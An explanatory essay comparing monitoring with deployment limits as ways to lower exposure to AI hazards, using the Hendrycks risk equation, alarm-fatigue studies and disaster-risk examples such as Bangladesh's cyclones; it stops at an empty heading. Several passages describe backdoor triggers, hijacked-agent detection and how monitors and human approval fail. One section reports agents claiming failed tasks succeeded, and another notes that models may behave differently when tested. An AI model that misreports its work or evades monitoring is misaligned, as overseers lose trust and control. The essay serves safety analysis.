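# Monitoring or Limiting Deployment: Two Ways to Lower Exposure to AI Hazards

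## What is exposure, and where does monitoring enter the risk equation?

Exposure to an AI hazard is the extent to which something dangerous about an AI system can reach people, property or other systems. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms no patients if none consult it, but it could reach thousands on a hospital's advice line. Monitoring and limits on deployment scope can both lower exposure. Monitoring means detecting hazards in or around an AI system, either by watching it in use or by inspecting the model before use. Limits on deployment scope restrict who may use the system, for which tasks, what it may connect to, and how far it may act without a person's approval. A widely used way of dividing machine learning (ML) safety research puts reducing exposure under monitoring, although the same researchers' examples of exposure from outside AI mostly involve keeping people away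 from the danger.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A wet floor illustrates the terms of the risk equation. The water is the hazard, a source of danger that could cause harm. Exposure is higher when more people cross the floor and when it stays slippery for longer, according to *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages whatever it reaches, which for a fall depends on things like age and bone density.

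Exposure is easy to confuse with probability, but the textbook distinguishes them. Probability is how likely a person is to slip once they are walking on the floor. Polishing the floor raises the probability, while a fire drill that sends everyone in the building across it raises the exposure.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing how AI might cause permanent catastrophe, put the three terms into an equation:

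**Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability**

"Hazard" here covers both how severe and how prevalent the danger is. The authors call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so a reader should not look for units. Hendrycks later split the hazard term into probability and severity and added up the result over every hazardous event *h*:

Risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

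This version comes with a similar warning about rigour. It is meant to show that raising any one term raises the risk, and that if any term is zero, the risk from that hazard is zero, however large the other terms are. In the textbook's example, a shark is a hazard but poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

Exposure and probability affect whether an accident happens, while severity and vulnerability affect how bad it is. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give an extended equation that divides the product of these terms by the ability to cope, or recover afterwards, which they say may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. In that case, reducing risk depends largely on the terms that act before an accident, including exposure.

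### The 2021 agenda and its footnote

The idea had entered the ML safety literature a year earlier, stated in words in an appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper, by researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, divided its research agenda for the field into four areas. Robustness research makes models withstand attackers and unusual events. Monitoring research identifies hazards. Alignment research builds models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety research addresses the wider setting in which people handle ML systems, for instance by using ML to defend against cyberattacks.

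Under monitoring, the 2021 agenda files three kinds of problem:

- **Anomaly detection.** A detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike what the system has met before, so that operators get a warning or a new form of misuse comes to light. The authors ask for high recall, the share of real hazards that a monitor detects, together with few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms grow tired of them. They were frank about the state of the art in 2021: detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous.
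- **Representative outputs.** A person overseeing a model has to know when to trust it and when to override it. Calibration helps: if a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on many days, rain should follow on 70% of them. So does honesty, in the sense of a model asserting only what it internally represents as true.
- **Hidden functionality.** Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. In the agenda's example, a face-recognition system at a building's entrance admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The same heading covers dangerous capabilities that developers did not expect a model to have.

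Most of this work yields information, but in a few places Hendrycks and colleagues also say how it should be used. An anomaly detector can switch the system to a cautious fallback mode, called a fail-safe policy, and refer the case to a person. They want better backdoor detectors so that developers can avoid deploying models with backdoors. In both cases, detecting a problem leads to limits on what the system does or whether it is deployed.

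A footnote in the appendix suggests that risk is a hazard's prevalence multiplied by the amount of exposure to it and by its harmful effect, using a wet floor as an example. A fan that dries the floor faster lowers the risk, which illustrates systemic safety. Young adults face less risk than the elderly because they are physically less vulnerable, an example of robustness. People who heed wet-floor signs have less exposure, which represents monitoring. The footnote ends by generalising to AI, stating that "monitoring reduces exposure to hazards".

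The sign in the example lowers exposure only when people "heed" it, by reading it and walking round. The water is still there and the corridor is still open, so someone looking at a phone is as exposed as before. A locked door, which the footnote doesn't mention, would keep even that person out.

The tables in the same appendix do not show whether monitoring reduces vulnerability or exposure. One table lists the agenda's research problems against five kinds of hazard, from known unknowns to adversaries, and anomaly detection is ticked for all five. But a tick means that the problem reduces vulnerability *or* exposure, without specifying which.

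### Plants, roads, vendors and ice

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika explained exposure with three examples from industry, traffic and computer security instead of the wet floor. *Risk Decomposition*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, adds a fourth, a crash on icy roads. The textbook uses a viral infection. The table lists these examples alongside the research areas that the 2022 paper matches to each term of the risk equation for AI.

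| Risk | Lower the hazard | Lower the exposure | Lower the vulnerability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak from a plant | Use less dangerous chemicals | Build far from populated areas | Give workers protective clothing | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
| Car crash | Drive slower | Choose less dangerous roads | Wear a seatbelt | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
| Data leak through an outside vendor | Hire more trusted vendors | Cut vendors' access to rooms that hold sensitive data | Encrypt the data | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
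| Crash on icy roads | Put grit on the roads | Drive only if essential | Wear a seatbelt; fit safety features | *Risk Decomposition* |
| Viral infection | Often out of reach | Wear masks, avoid large gatherings, wash hands, quarantine | Get vaccinated, stay healthy | Hendrycks |
| Harm involving an AI system | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness | Hendrycks and Mazeika |

In the first five rows, every entry under exposure separates people or property from the danger, or limits how often they meet. None of these measures is a form of detection. The plant's distance from town protects residents whether or not anyone notices the leak, and a vendor without a key cannot copy the files in the room. A driver does need to know beforehand which roads are dangerous and that there is ice, but the 2022 paper counts only the choice of road, or the decision to stay at home, as lower exposure. The last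 row lists a different kind of measure, and the paper gives no argument for the change.

The vendor case is the closest to AI, because it concerns access that an organisation grants and can withdraw. The AI equivalent is to give the system no access to the database that holds the sensitive records. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend something similar in their list of safe design principles, which includes least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. They do not connect this rule with the exposure term. They also do not treat monitoring as the only way to lower exposure, since they say that systemic safety can reduce all three terms.

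### The assignment in the textbook

The textbook's chapter on safety engineering also assigns monitoring to exposure, but adds avoidance when Hendrycks writes of reducing "exposure to hazards by monitoring and avoiding them". This wording is better because the plant, the roads and the quarantine all involve avoidance. The research topics listed for exposure are transparency, trojan (or backdoor) detection and anomaly detection, which are all ways of finding things out.

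A worked example in the chapter takes as its hazard proxy gaming, in which a system learns to score well on an imperfect stand-in for its makers' goal. To lower exposure, Hendrycks proposes better monitoring for odd behaviour, so that people can catch the gaming early. He puts limits on the AI's power under hazard level instead, because a weaker system would do less harm, and puts reducing people's dependence on AIs under vulnerability.

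Each placement is defensible. Relying on AI for everything would make a society more vulnerable to a failure. But depending less on a system usually also means using it for fewer things, which reduces exposure in the same way as driving only when essential. These terms are loosely defined, so one measure can fall under more than one of them, and classifying measures this way shows little about which does more good.

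Elsewhere in the chapter, Hendrycks does apply exposure to an AI system in the ordinary sense. As an example of greater exposure bringing greater risk, he says an autonomous vehicle is much more likely to make a mistake on a journey that requires 1,000 decisions than on one that requires 10. If the vehicle gets 99.9% of its decisions right and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 1% over ten decisions and about 63% over a thousand. Leaving fewer decisions to the machine would lower that chance without a monitor. Hendrycks also advises against connecting AIs to the internet unnecessarily or giving them high-level access to confidential information, but he places this advice under least privilege, as the 2022 paper did.

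### Two senses of "expose"

*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, from the Center for AI Safety, also defines monitoring as research that reduces exposure as much as possible and lets people identify hazards before they grow. In a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks described the aim as trying to identify hazards in models "or reduce our exposure to them". The "or" could mean that reducing exposure is a separate task, or that it is another name for identifying hazards.

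*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an engineer from the oil and gas industry who took the course, objects that exposure ought to mean exposing oneself to a hazard that is present, whereas monitoring seems to be about exposing a hazard that would otherwise stay hidden. The same engineer's notes, *summary of ml safety course*, show how easily the two meanings can be confused. They illustrate exposure by how often a person meets possible flu carriers and say that monitoring reduces it, but the closing recap describes monitoring as "identifying model exposures".

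The objection applies more to the wording than to the practice. In the review's own example, an alarm that sounds when a floor is wet could lead people to walk around the patch or prompt someone to mop it. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, replied in a comment printed in the review that anomaly detection could recognise situations in which an AI system would be dangerous to use and stop its use there. This would reduce exposure, but it would also be a limit on deployment, triggered by a detector.

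The question is difficult partly because the texts differ in whose exposure they mean. In the chemical-plant example, they mean the neighbours' exposure. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that anomaly detection reduces an *operator's* exposure, while the 2021 agenda says that robustness makes *systems* less vulnerable, which treats the ML system as the thing in danger. Assigning monitoring to exposure makes the most sense on that last reading, because if the hazard is a strange input that threatens the model, a detector can intercept the input before it reaches the model. For a patient, a pedestrian or a bank's customers, the hazard is the model's own behaviour, and a detector protects them only if something stops that behaviour from reaching them.

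For reasons of scope, the 2021 agenda focused on technical research and left policy largely to others, and its footnote about a wet floor was not meant as a theory of exposure. Still, a later paper, a course and a textbook all kept its assignment of monitoring to exposure. If a warning lowers exposure only when someone or something acts on it, how much of the reduction is due to monitoring, and when would it be better to restrict the system from the start?

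## By what steps does monitoring an AI system lower exposure?

Monitoring lowers exposure to an AI hazard in four steps. The monitor must cover the activity in which the hazard arises, detect the hazard, and alert someone or trigger an automatic fallback, such as blocking the action. The person or fallback must then respond before the harm occurs. If any step fails, people are as exposed as they would be without a monitor.

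A simple formula summarises the chain:

**Share of harm averted = coverage × recall × probability of a timely response**

Coverage is the share of the hazardous activity that the monitor can observe. An AI agent, for example, is a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. A monitor that reads the agent's messages, but not the commands it runs on a company's servers, could miss most of the ways the agent might do damage. Recall applies only to the activity that the monitor covers. The probability of a timely response is the chance that a person or a program stops a detected hazard before it does harm. That chance is highest when a detector picks up unusual behaviour before the system drifts into a more hazardous state, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe.

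If all three numbers are 90%, the monitor averts about 73% of the harm, and exposure in the risk equation falls by that much. If any of them is zero, the monitor averts none. Better detection therefore achieves little if someone reads the alerts only once a week. The formula also treats every hazard as equally harmful, so a monitor that misses the few worst cases will avert less harm than the formula predicts.

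Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that monitoring "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". They say it works only if its signals reliably trigger timely interventions, such as human review, access restrictions or a rollback of the system. Their judgment partly reflects how they classify safeguards, because they discuss automatic blocks separately, as guardrails. A monitor connected to an automatic block does reduce risk directly. They also warn that signals can go out of date as users and models change, so a monitor's recall may fall below what the developer measured at launch.

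### False alarms

To apply the formula to live anomaly detection, suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks a month for a company, and 100 of them contain a harmful error. The monitor covers every task, detects 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a harmful error | 100 | 90 |
| Without one | 99,900 | 999 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,089 |

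Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. If staff deal with 80% of the real alarms in time, they avert 72 of the 100 errors, matching the formula (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Of the other 28, the monitor misses 10 and staff reach 18 too late. At ten minutes an alarm, checking would take about 180 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. Most of that time would be spent on tasks with nothing wrong.

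So few alarms are real because harmful tasks are so rare. There are 999 harmless tasks for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless tasks produces many false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, accounts for the base rate by setting two conditions for an informative monitor. The monitor must miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases, and at least 70% of its alerts must be real when 8% of cases are bad. For 70% of alarms to be real in the invented example, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless task in 2,600.

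Existing detectors are some way from that. The best detector in *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on misbehaving agents, used a language model as a judge and caught 95.4% of the rogue runs, while wrongly flagging 5.6% of the others. About 8% of the test runs were rogue, so 60% of the alerts were real, which is workable. If only one run in a thousand were rogue, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 2% of the alerts were real.

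*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a less favourable case. Given one attacked run and one normal run, one of its detectors ranks the attacked run as more suspicious about 88% of the time. But when the alarm threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs are attacked, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, which implies false alarms on about a fifth of normal runs. The researchers calculate that only 0.4% of alerts would be real if attacks fell to one run in a thousand. The share of real alerts also depends on what the normal runs are like. At the 2% attack rate, it is 11.7% if all the normal runs are plainly benign, but only 3.9% if they are all hard cases. A buyer whose ordinary work looks suspicious therefore learns little from a vendor's false-alarm figure.

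### Alarm fatigue

The least certain figure in the invented example is the 80% of true alarms that staff handle in time, because those staff also get eleven false alarms for every true one. People who receive many false or unimportant alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop noticing them, which is called alarm fatigue. The best measurements of it come from hospitals.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% recorded episodes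 too short to need treatment. Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms went off before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, examined whether nurses respond more slowly after more alarms that need no action. They filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how long each took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded in an unattended room. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient's monitors had produced fewer than 30 alarms needing no action in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if they had produced 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.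 The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill each child was, so alarm fatigue may not account for the whole difference.

People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which the company replaced one ordinary request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

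In the formula's terms, coverage and recall were both 100%, since every tester saw the dangerous command, but the chain still averted less than a seventh of the harm. Growing fatigue explains only part of that, because most testers approved the command even early on. The test environment may also have made them less careful than they would be with their own files. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve requests out of habit. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

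*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, beyond some point, referring more cases to a person makes a system less safe. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. The routine referrals draw on the same limited attention that the dangerous action needs. In the invented example, suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, which raises recall to 98% and false alarms to 5%. Staff now receive 98 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. If they can handle only 60% of the true ones in time, they avert 59 errors instead of 72, although the monitor detects more.

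The obvious remedy is to refer fewer and more important cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. But people disagree about which actions those are. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Attackers may also try to wear reviewers out, according to Google DeepMind work cited in the Singapore document.

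An organisation may not notice that its reviewers have stopped reviewing, because someone still clears the alerts and the records look fine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can check, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

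An automatic response removes the tired reviewer from the chain, but then every false alarm interrupts the system's work. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that count both effects. They score how safe a system is after each prediction that its ML model makes, and how far it gets with its task, then average over the situations in which it is supposed to work:

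- **Safety gain** is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without one.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety it would have with a perfect model minus its safety with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is its progress on the task without the monitor minus its progress with one.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the model's errors create. Dividing safety gain by that total gives the share of harm averted.

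Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, sun flare, noise or another fault. The monitor stopped the car if it detected low contrast or an object that appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It did well at catching the vision model's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187 and a residual hazard of 0.060, so it removed about three quarters of the hazard while reducing availability by only 0.065. It did much worse at preventing accidents. About 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented half of those while cutting the car's availability by 80%.

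The sample was small. There were 53 runs, so the monitor prevented about four of eight accidents. The simulated car stopped instantly, which made the response look better than it would be on a road. Each run also ended at the first emergency stop, so one false alarm cut off all the driving that would have followed, which makes the 80% look worse. The difference between the two scores still matters, because a monitor can catch most of a model's errors and miss many of the ones that lead to a crash.

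False alarms can also be dangerous in themselves, which the simple formula leaves out. In another of the tests, a drone that had lost its position looked for somewhere safe to land, and a monitor could reject the sites its vision model proposed. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged on where the drone would come down. Sometimes it rejected a good site when there was no other, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was.

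### Outputs that tell a person when to override

Calibrated outputs leave it to the person overseeing a system to detect its errors. The model attaches a probability to each answer, and the overseer checks or overrides the doubtful ones. Exposure falls only if the model assigns lower probabilities to its wrong answers and the overseer acts on those probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell when to override a model may defer to it too much.

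Calibration alone is not enough to find harmful errors. In the invented example, 99.9% of the agent's tasks contain no harmful error. An agent that reported 99.9% confidence on every task would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help the overseer find the 100 bad ones. The overseer needs the agent to report lower confidence on those tasks than on the others.

Agents often fail to give even a basic signal of this kind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined what agents said at the end of tasks they had failed. In 9,876 runs on simulated customer-service tasks, the share of failures that an agent reported as successes ranged from 3% in one domain to between 45% and 48% in others. An overseer who relied on those reports would have had no reason to step in. Language models acting as judges were poor at spotting the false reports. Simple text classifiers found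 four to eight times as many for the same amount of human review, which makes them useful for deciding what to look at first. For higher-stakes uses, the paper recommends checking what the agent did against the actual state of the system it was working on, which takes more effort but doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

### Inspection before release

Developers can inspect a model for backdoors and dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Compared with live monitoring, this may give them weeks instead of seconds to respond, and one finding can protect every future user without anyone having to stay alert.

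Finding a hazard does not by itself lower anyone's exposure to it. Suppose inspectors discover that a hidden trigger makes an agent delete its user's files. If the company releases the agent anyway, its customers are as exposed as they would have been without the inspection. The company could instead withhold the agent, release it without permission to delete anything, or release it only to a few customers who keep backups. In each of these safer cases, a decision about deployment lowers the exposure, and the inspection provides the reason for that decision.

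Developers can also remove a dangerous capability or train the model so that it never acquires it, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. In the risk equation, this lowers the hazard but does not change exposure. Success may be hard to confirm because, as they point out, a capability that seems to be gone may only be hidden or partly removed.

The formula still applies, but coverage now means the share of a model's possible behaviour that the tests examine, which can be low. Hendrycks and colleagues give the harmless example of an image generator whose users found, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, regularly fails to find problems before deployment. A system may also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen built cars that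 evaded emissions monitors, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that training could inadvertently reward AI agents for similar behaviour.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

The strongest case for monitoring in the 2021 agenda concerns "unknown unknowns", unidentified hazards whose properties are also unknown. The appendix has a table matching research problems to hazards, which marks all three kinds of monitoring as helping with unknown unknowns, but not work on withstanding attackers or on stopping models from gaming their objectives.

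With misuse, for example, a company can forbid only the uses of a model that it has thought of, and malicious users have an incentive to try something new because familiar strategies are easier to identify and prevent. An anomaly detector can work without a description of the attack if it has a good representation of normal use. Once people have seen the new hazard, it can become what the agenda calls a "known unknown", which they can study and plan for.

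The formula counts only the harm that a response averts in the current case. But an alarm that comes too late for the first victim may still protect later ones if someone investigates it and changes the system. The agenda therefore calls for detectors that help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it is a nuisance or a danger.

It is hard to know how well a detector does this, because nobody can count the hazards that everyone has missed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest planting hidden flaws in models to see whether detection methods find them. This is a sensible test, but it measures recall only for the kinds of flaw that researchers think to plant. Recall for new kinds could be much lower.

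## How do disaster-risk practitioners lower exposure?

Disaster-risk practitioners lower exposure mainly by keeping people and property out of dangerous places. When people already live in such a place and cannot reasonably leave permanently, practitioners evacuate them for a few hours or days as a hazard approaches. Evacuation depends on early warning, which means detecting a hazard and alerting people in time to act. It can fail at several points between the forecast and people's arrival at a shelter, unlike a ban on building in a flood plain.

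*Exposure* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and "other tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas". By this definition, a family living on a flood plain is exposed even in dry weather. Planners can therefore measure exposure before a disaster happens by counting the people or buildings in the area.

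Two typhoons in 2013 show how much location matters. Typhoon Lekima's winds peaked at around 240 km/h that October, but it harmed no people or property, according to *Exposure*, a guide on PreventionWeb, UNDRR's information website. Typhoon Haiyan affected 11 million people the following month, with more than 6,000 casualties and losses of over US$1.5 billion. The comparison is imperfect because Haiyan was stronger, with winds of 315 km/h. But both were Category 5 typhoons, the highest category, and PreventionWeb attributes the difference in harm to what lay in their paths.

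Exposure may matter more than vulnerability when the hazard is extreme. PreventionWeb's example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which put everyone within its reach at risk, whatever their income or social class.

### Keeping people away permanently

Land-use planning lowers future exposure by steering new building away from dangerous ground. UNISDR's *Terminology on disaster risk reduction* (2003), a glossary from the agency now called UNDRR, describes how planners can discourage dense settlement in hazard-prone areas and put hospitals, roads and power lines elsewhere. The strictest rules allow no settlement in high-risk zones, and UNDRR's *Prevention* (2017) lists such rules among the measures that can remove a disaster risk completely.

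In *Cities and Settlements by the Sea*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, states with "very high confidence" that the most effective way to limit the growth of coastal risk is to avoid new development in places prone to major flooding or sea level rise. The paper also covers the alternatives for places where people have already built.

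Zoning works less well in fast-growing cities. PreventionWeb warns that a plan taking three years or more to prepare may be out of date by the time a city adopts it, and even a good plan has no effect unless someone enforces it. Poor families also need land near jobs, and the land they can afford there may flood.

Relocation moves people who already live in the hazard's path. The IPCC calls it retreat, and again has very high confidence that it can effectively reduce city residents' exposure to coastal hazards. Native villages in Alaska are already moving, and some small islands have bought land in other countries. Most relocation so far has happened only after a disaster. It can cut people off from their livelihoods and places that matter to them, and a shortage of suitable, affordable land often hinders it.

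Governments can also buy homes in flood-prone areas from willing owners and clear the plots. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has helped pay for these buyouts since the late 1980s, on condition that the land stays open. In a 2019 study in *Science Advances*, Mach and colleagues counted more than 40,000 of them between 1989 and 2017. Each buyout permanently removes a home from the flood's path, but the count doesn't measure how much damage they prevented or show whether the sellers moved somewhere safer. The IPCC also finds only limited evidence on what retreat costs.

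Regulators apply the same idea to industrial hazards through separation distances. The European Union's Seveso III Directive, its law on major chemical accidents, requires land-use policies to take account of the need for safe distances between hazardous plants and places such as homes and public buildings. In the United States, a nuclear reactor must have an exclusion area around it, where the operator controls all activity and can remove people. Around that lies a low population zone, where the number and density of residents must be low enough for the authorities to have a reasonable chance of sheltering or evacuating them in a serious accident.

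The IPCC's *Responding to Sea Level Rise* goes further in favour of permanent measures, stating that only avoidance and relocation can remove coastal risks for the coming decades. Other measures delay the harm or leave a growing risk behind. This reasoning suits sea level rise particularly well, because the water will keep rising and people cannot leave for a while and then return. It is weaker for a storm that threatens a town for two days every ten years. The fact sheet also acknowledges that large-scale relocation has immense cultural, political, social and economic costs.

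### Evacuation and early warning

PreventionWeb puts land-use planning and decisions about location first, followed by evacuation where people cannot avoid exposure. In its example, the 2004 tsunami, it says timely evacuation would have been the only possible way to save lives. UNDRR's *Global status of multi-hazard early warning systems* similarly treats prevention as the primary goal, with early warning for when prevention is not possible.

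Moving people permanently off the coast of Bangladesh is hardly an option. About 35 million people live there, and *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* gives the population density as 723 people per square kilometre. Cyclones come in particular seasons and take days to approach, so people can stay for most of the year and leave when one threatens.

UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017) lists four elements that an effective system may include:

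- knowledge of the risks, from data collected in advance;
- detection and forecasting of the hazard and its likely consequences;
- an official warning that reaches people and tells them what they need to know;
- preparedness to respond to it.

A failure in one element can make the whole warning system fail, as when someone walks past a wet-floor sign without reading it. A much worse failure occurred when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008. International forecasters warned of it several days ahead, but the information spread poorly and evacuation came late. More than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead, according to Haque, Hashizume and colleagues in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*. The paper contrasts Nargis with Cyclone Yasi, which hit Queensland, Australia, in 2011 with winds of 285 km/h. The authorities completed the evacuation, including hospitals, more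 than four hours before Yasi arrived, and nobody died as a direct result of the storm. Australia is also far richer than Myanmar, so the difference in deaths does not measure the effect of warnings alone.

Comparisons across many countries have the same difficulty. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* compared death rates from floods and storms in 2000–09 with those in 2014–23. The rates fell by 73% in countries with health early warning systems that use climate information, and by 21% in countries without them. But countries with such systems probably also have better hospitals, roads and buildings, which may account for some of the improvement.

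People may stay home even when they trust a warning. In *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*, Alam (2026) interviewed 362 heads of household aged 59 or over who lived within three kilometres of the Bangladeshi coast. Of those interviewed, 94% trusted cyclone warnings, compared with 54% in 1991, but 37% had stayed at home during the most recent severe cyclone. These figures come from a convenience sample of older people, and the rise in trust is approximate because the interviews took place three decades after 1991.

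About half of those who stayed had a sturdy house, so staying may have been sensible for them. Others did not want to leave animals, elderly relatives or belongings. Some feared theft, and some had nowhere to go. On the island of Maheskhali, 10 of the 33 respondents said they went to a public shelter but returned home because it was full. Residents also complained of past false alarms about storm surges, a problem hospital staff also have with their monitors.

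People who wait to see whether a storm is serious may leave too late. Alam found that fallen trees and flooded dirt roads can make even a 500-metre journey impossible. Evacuation also leaves property behind, so people may stay in danger to protect it. Bangladesh built raised mounds, called *killas*, to keep livestock above the surge, but people seldom used the isolated ones because they did not want to drive their animals so far. Mounds combined with shelters for people worked better and let farmers save their cattle without staying behind with them.

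### Bangladesh's cyclone deaths since 1970

Bangladesh has the best-known record of success with early warning. The table compares three cyclones that Alam places in Category 4 by wind speed. The death tolls come from Haque and colleagues, except for the lower estimate for 1970, which comes from *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. The evacuation rates come from earlier studies that Alam reviewed.

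| Cyclone | Deaths | Share of people who evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to more than 500,000 | Under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | Almost 140,000 | 30.5% |
| Sidr, 2007 | 4,234 | 41.4% |

The 1970 cyclone killed about 71 to 118 times as many people as Sidr did in 2007, depending on the estimate. Over the same period, Bangladesh greatly improved its warnings. The Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which began after the 1970 disaster, trained volunteers to carry warnings from house to house. The country went from one radar system in 1970 to five in 2020, according to an article by Bishop Grosseteste University in England on research by two of its lecturers. Haque and colleagues credit the warning before Sidr with a successful evacuation and fewer deaths than expected.

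But Bangladesh was also building shelters. According to Alam, the number rose from 44 in 1970 to 2,500 in 2018. The average distance to a shelter fell from four kilometres to about one over three decades. The country also built some 4,000 kilometres of coastal embankments and replanted about 1,200 square kilometres of mangrove forest. Houses became sturdier too. In Alam's survey, the share of respondents living in single-storey brick or part-brick homes rose from 3% to 17%.

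The 1991 cyclone shows how little a warning can achieve on its own. The authorities spread the warning successfully, but about 70% of people stayed put. Many distrusted the message, feared robbery or had no shelter to go to. Haque and colleagues report that flooding also left only two in five shelters usable.

Evacuation rates give a rough estimate of how much of the later fall in deaths came from more people leaving. Between 1991 and 2007, the share of people who stayed fell from 69.5% to 58.6%, while deaths fell by 97%. If everyone who left had survived, and those who stayed had been as likely to die in 2007 as in 1991, deaths would have fallen by only about 16%, to roughly 118,000.

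This calculation is crude. The two surveys questioned 2,000 and 331 people, and may have covered places that faced quite different levels of danger. If those who left in 2007 came mostly from the lowest ground, the extra evacuation saved far more lives than calculated. Still, the gap is so wide that a higher evacuation rate is unlikely to explain most of it. Differences between the storms, and in the protection available to people who stayed, must have mattered a great deal.

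Storm tracks are one likely reason. Md. Tariqul Islam, one of the BGU lecturers, points out that every severe cyclone between 1991 and 2020 made landfall either on the Sundarbans, a huge coastal mangrove forest that weakens storms, or west of Bangladesh's border. The lecturer expects a cyclone on the central or eastern coast to kill more people than the recent ones did. Wind categories don't account for where a storm lands, and they are a poor guide to the storm surge, which causes most of the casualties.

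The years since Sidr have tested Bangladesh even less, because no Category 4 cyclone has made landfall there. Cyclone deaths are concentrated in a few storms. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* found that two of them, Gorky and Nargis, caused more than two-thirds of the world's cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009. A country can therefore have low death tolls for many years without having tested its defences against the worst case.

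Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the different measures. Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, reports that supporters of cyclone shelters credit the shelters, while the World Health Organization has pointed to better coordination and faster intervention. Haque and colleagues say that death rates can be twice as high among people without access to sturdy shelter. They also found lower death rates in households with radios, though these households may also have had stronger houses. They concluded that there was no scientific evidence on the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness programmes, although together these seemed to have saved a great many lives.

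There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between warnings and shelters, since a family generally needs both to hear the warning and to have somewhere to go. If the two save lives only in combination, the number saved by warnings depends on whether the shelters already exist.

### Exposure, preparedness or coping capacity?

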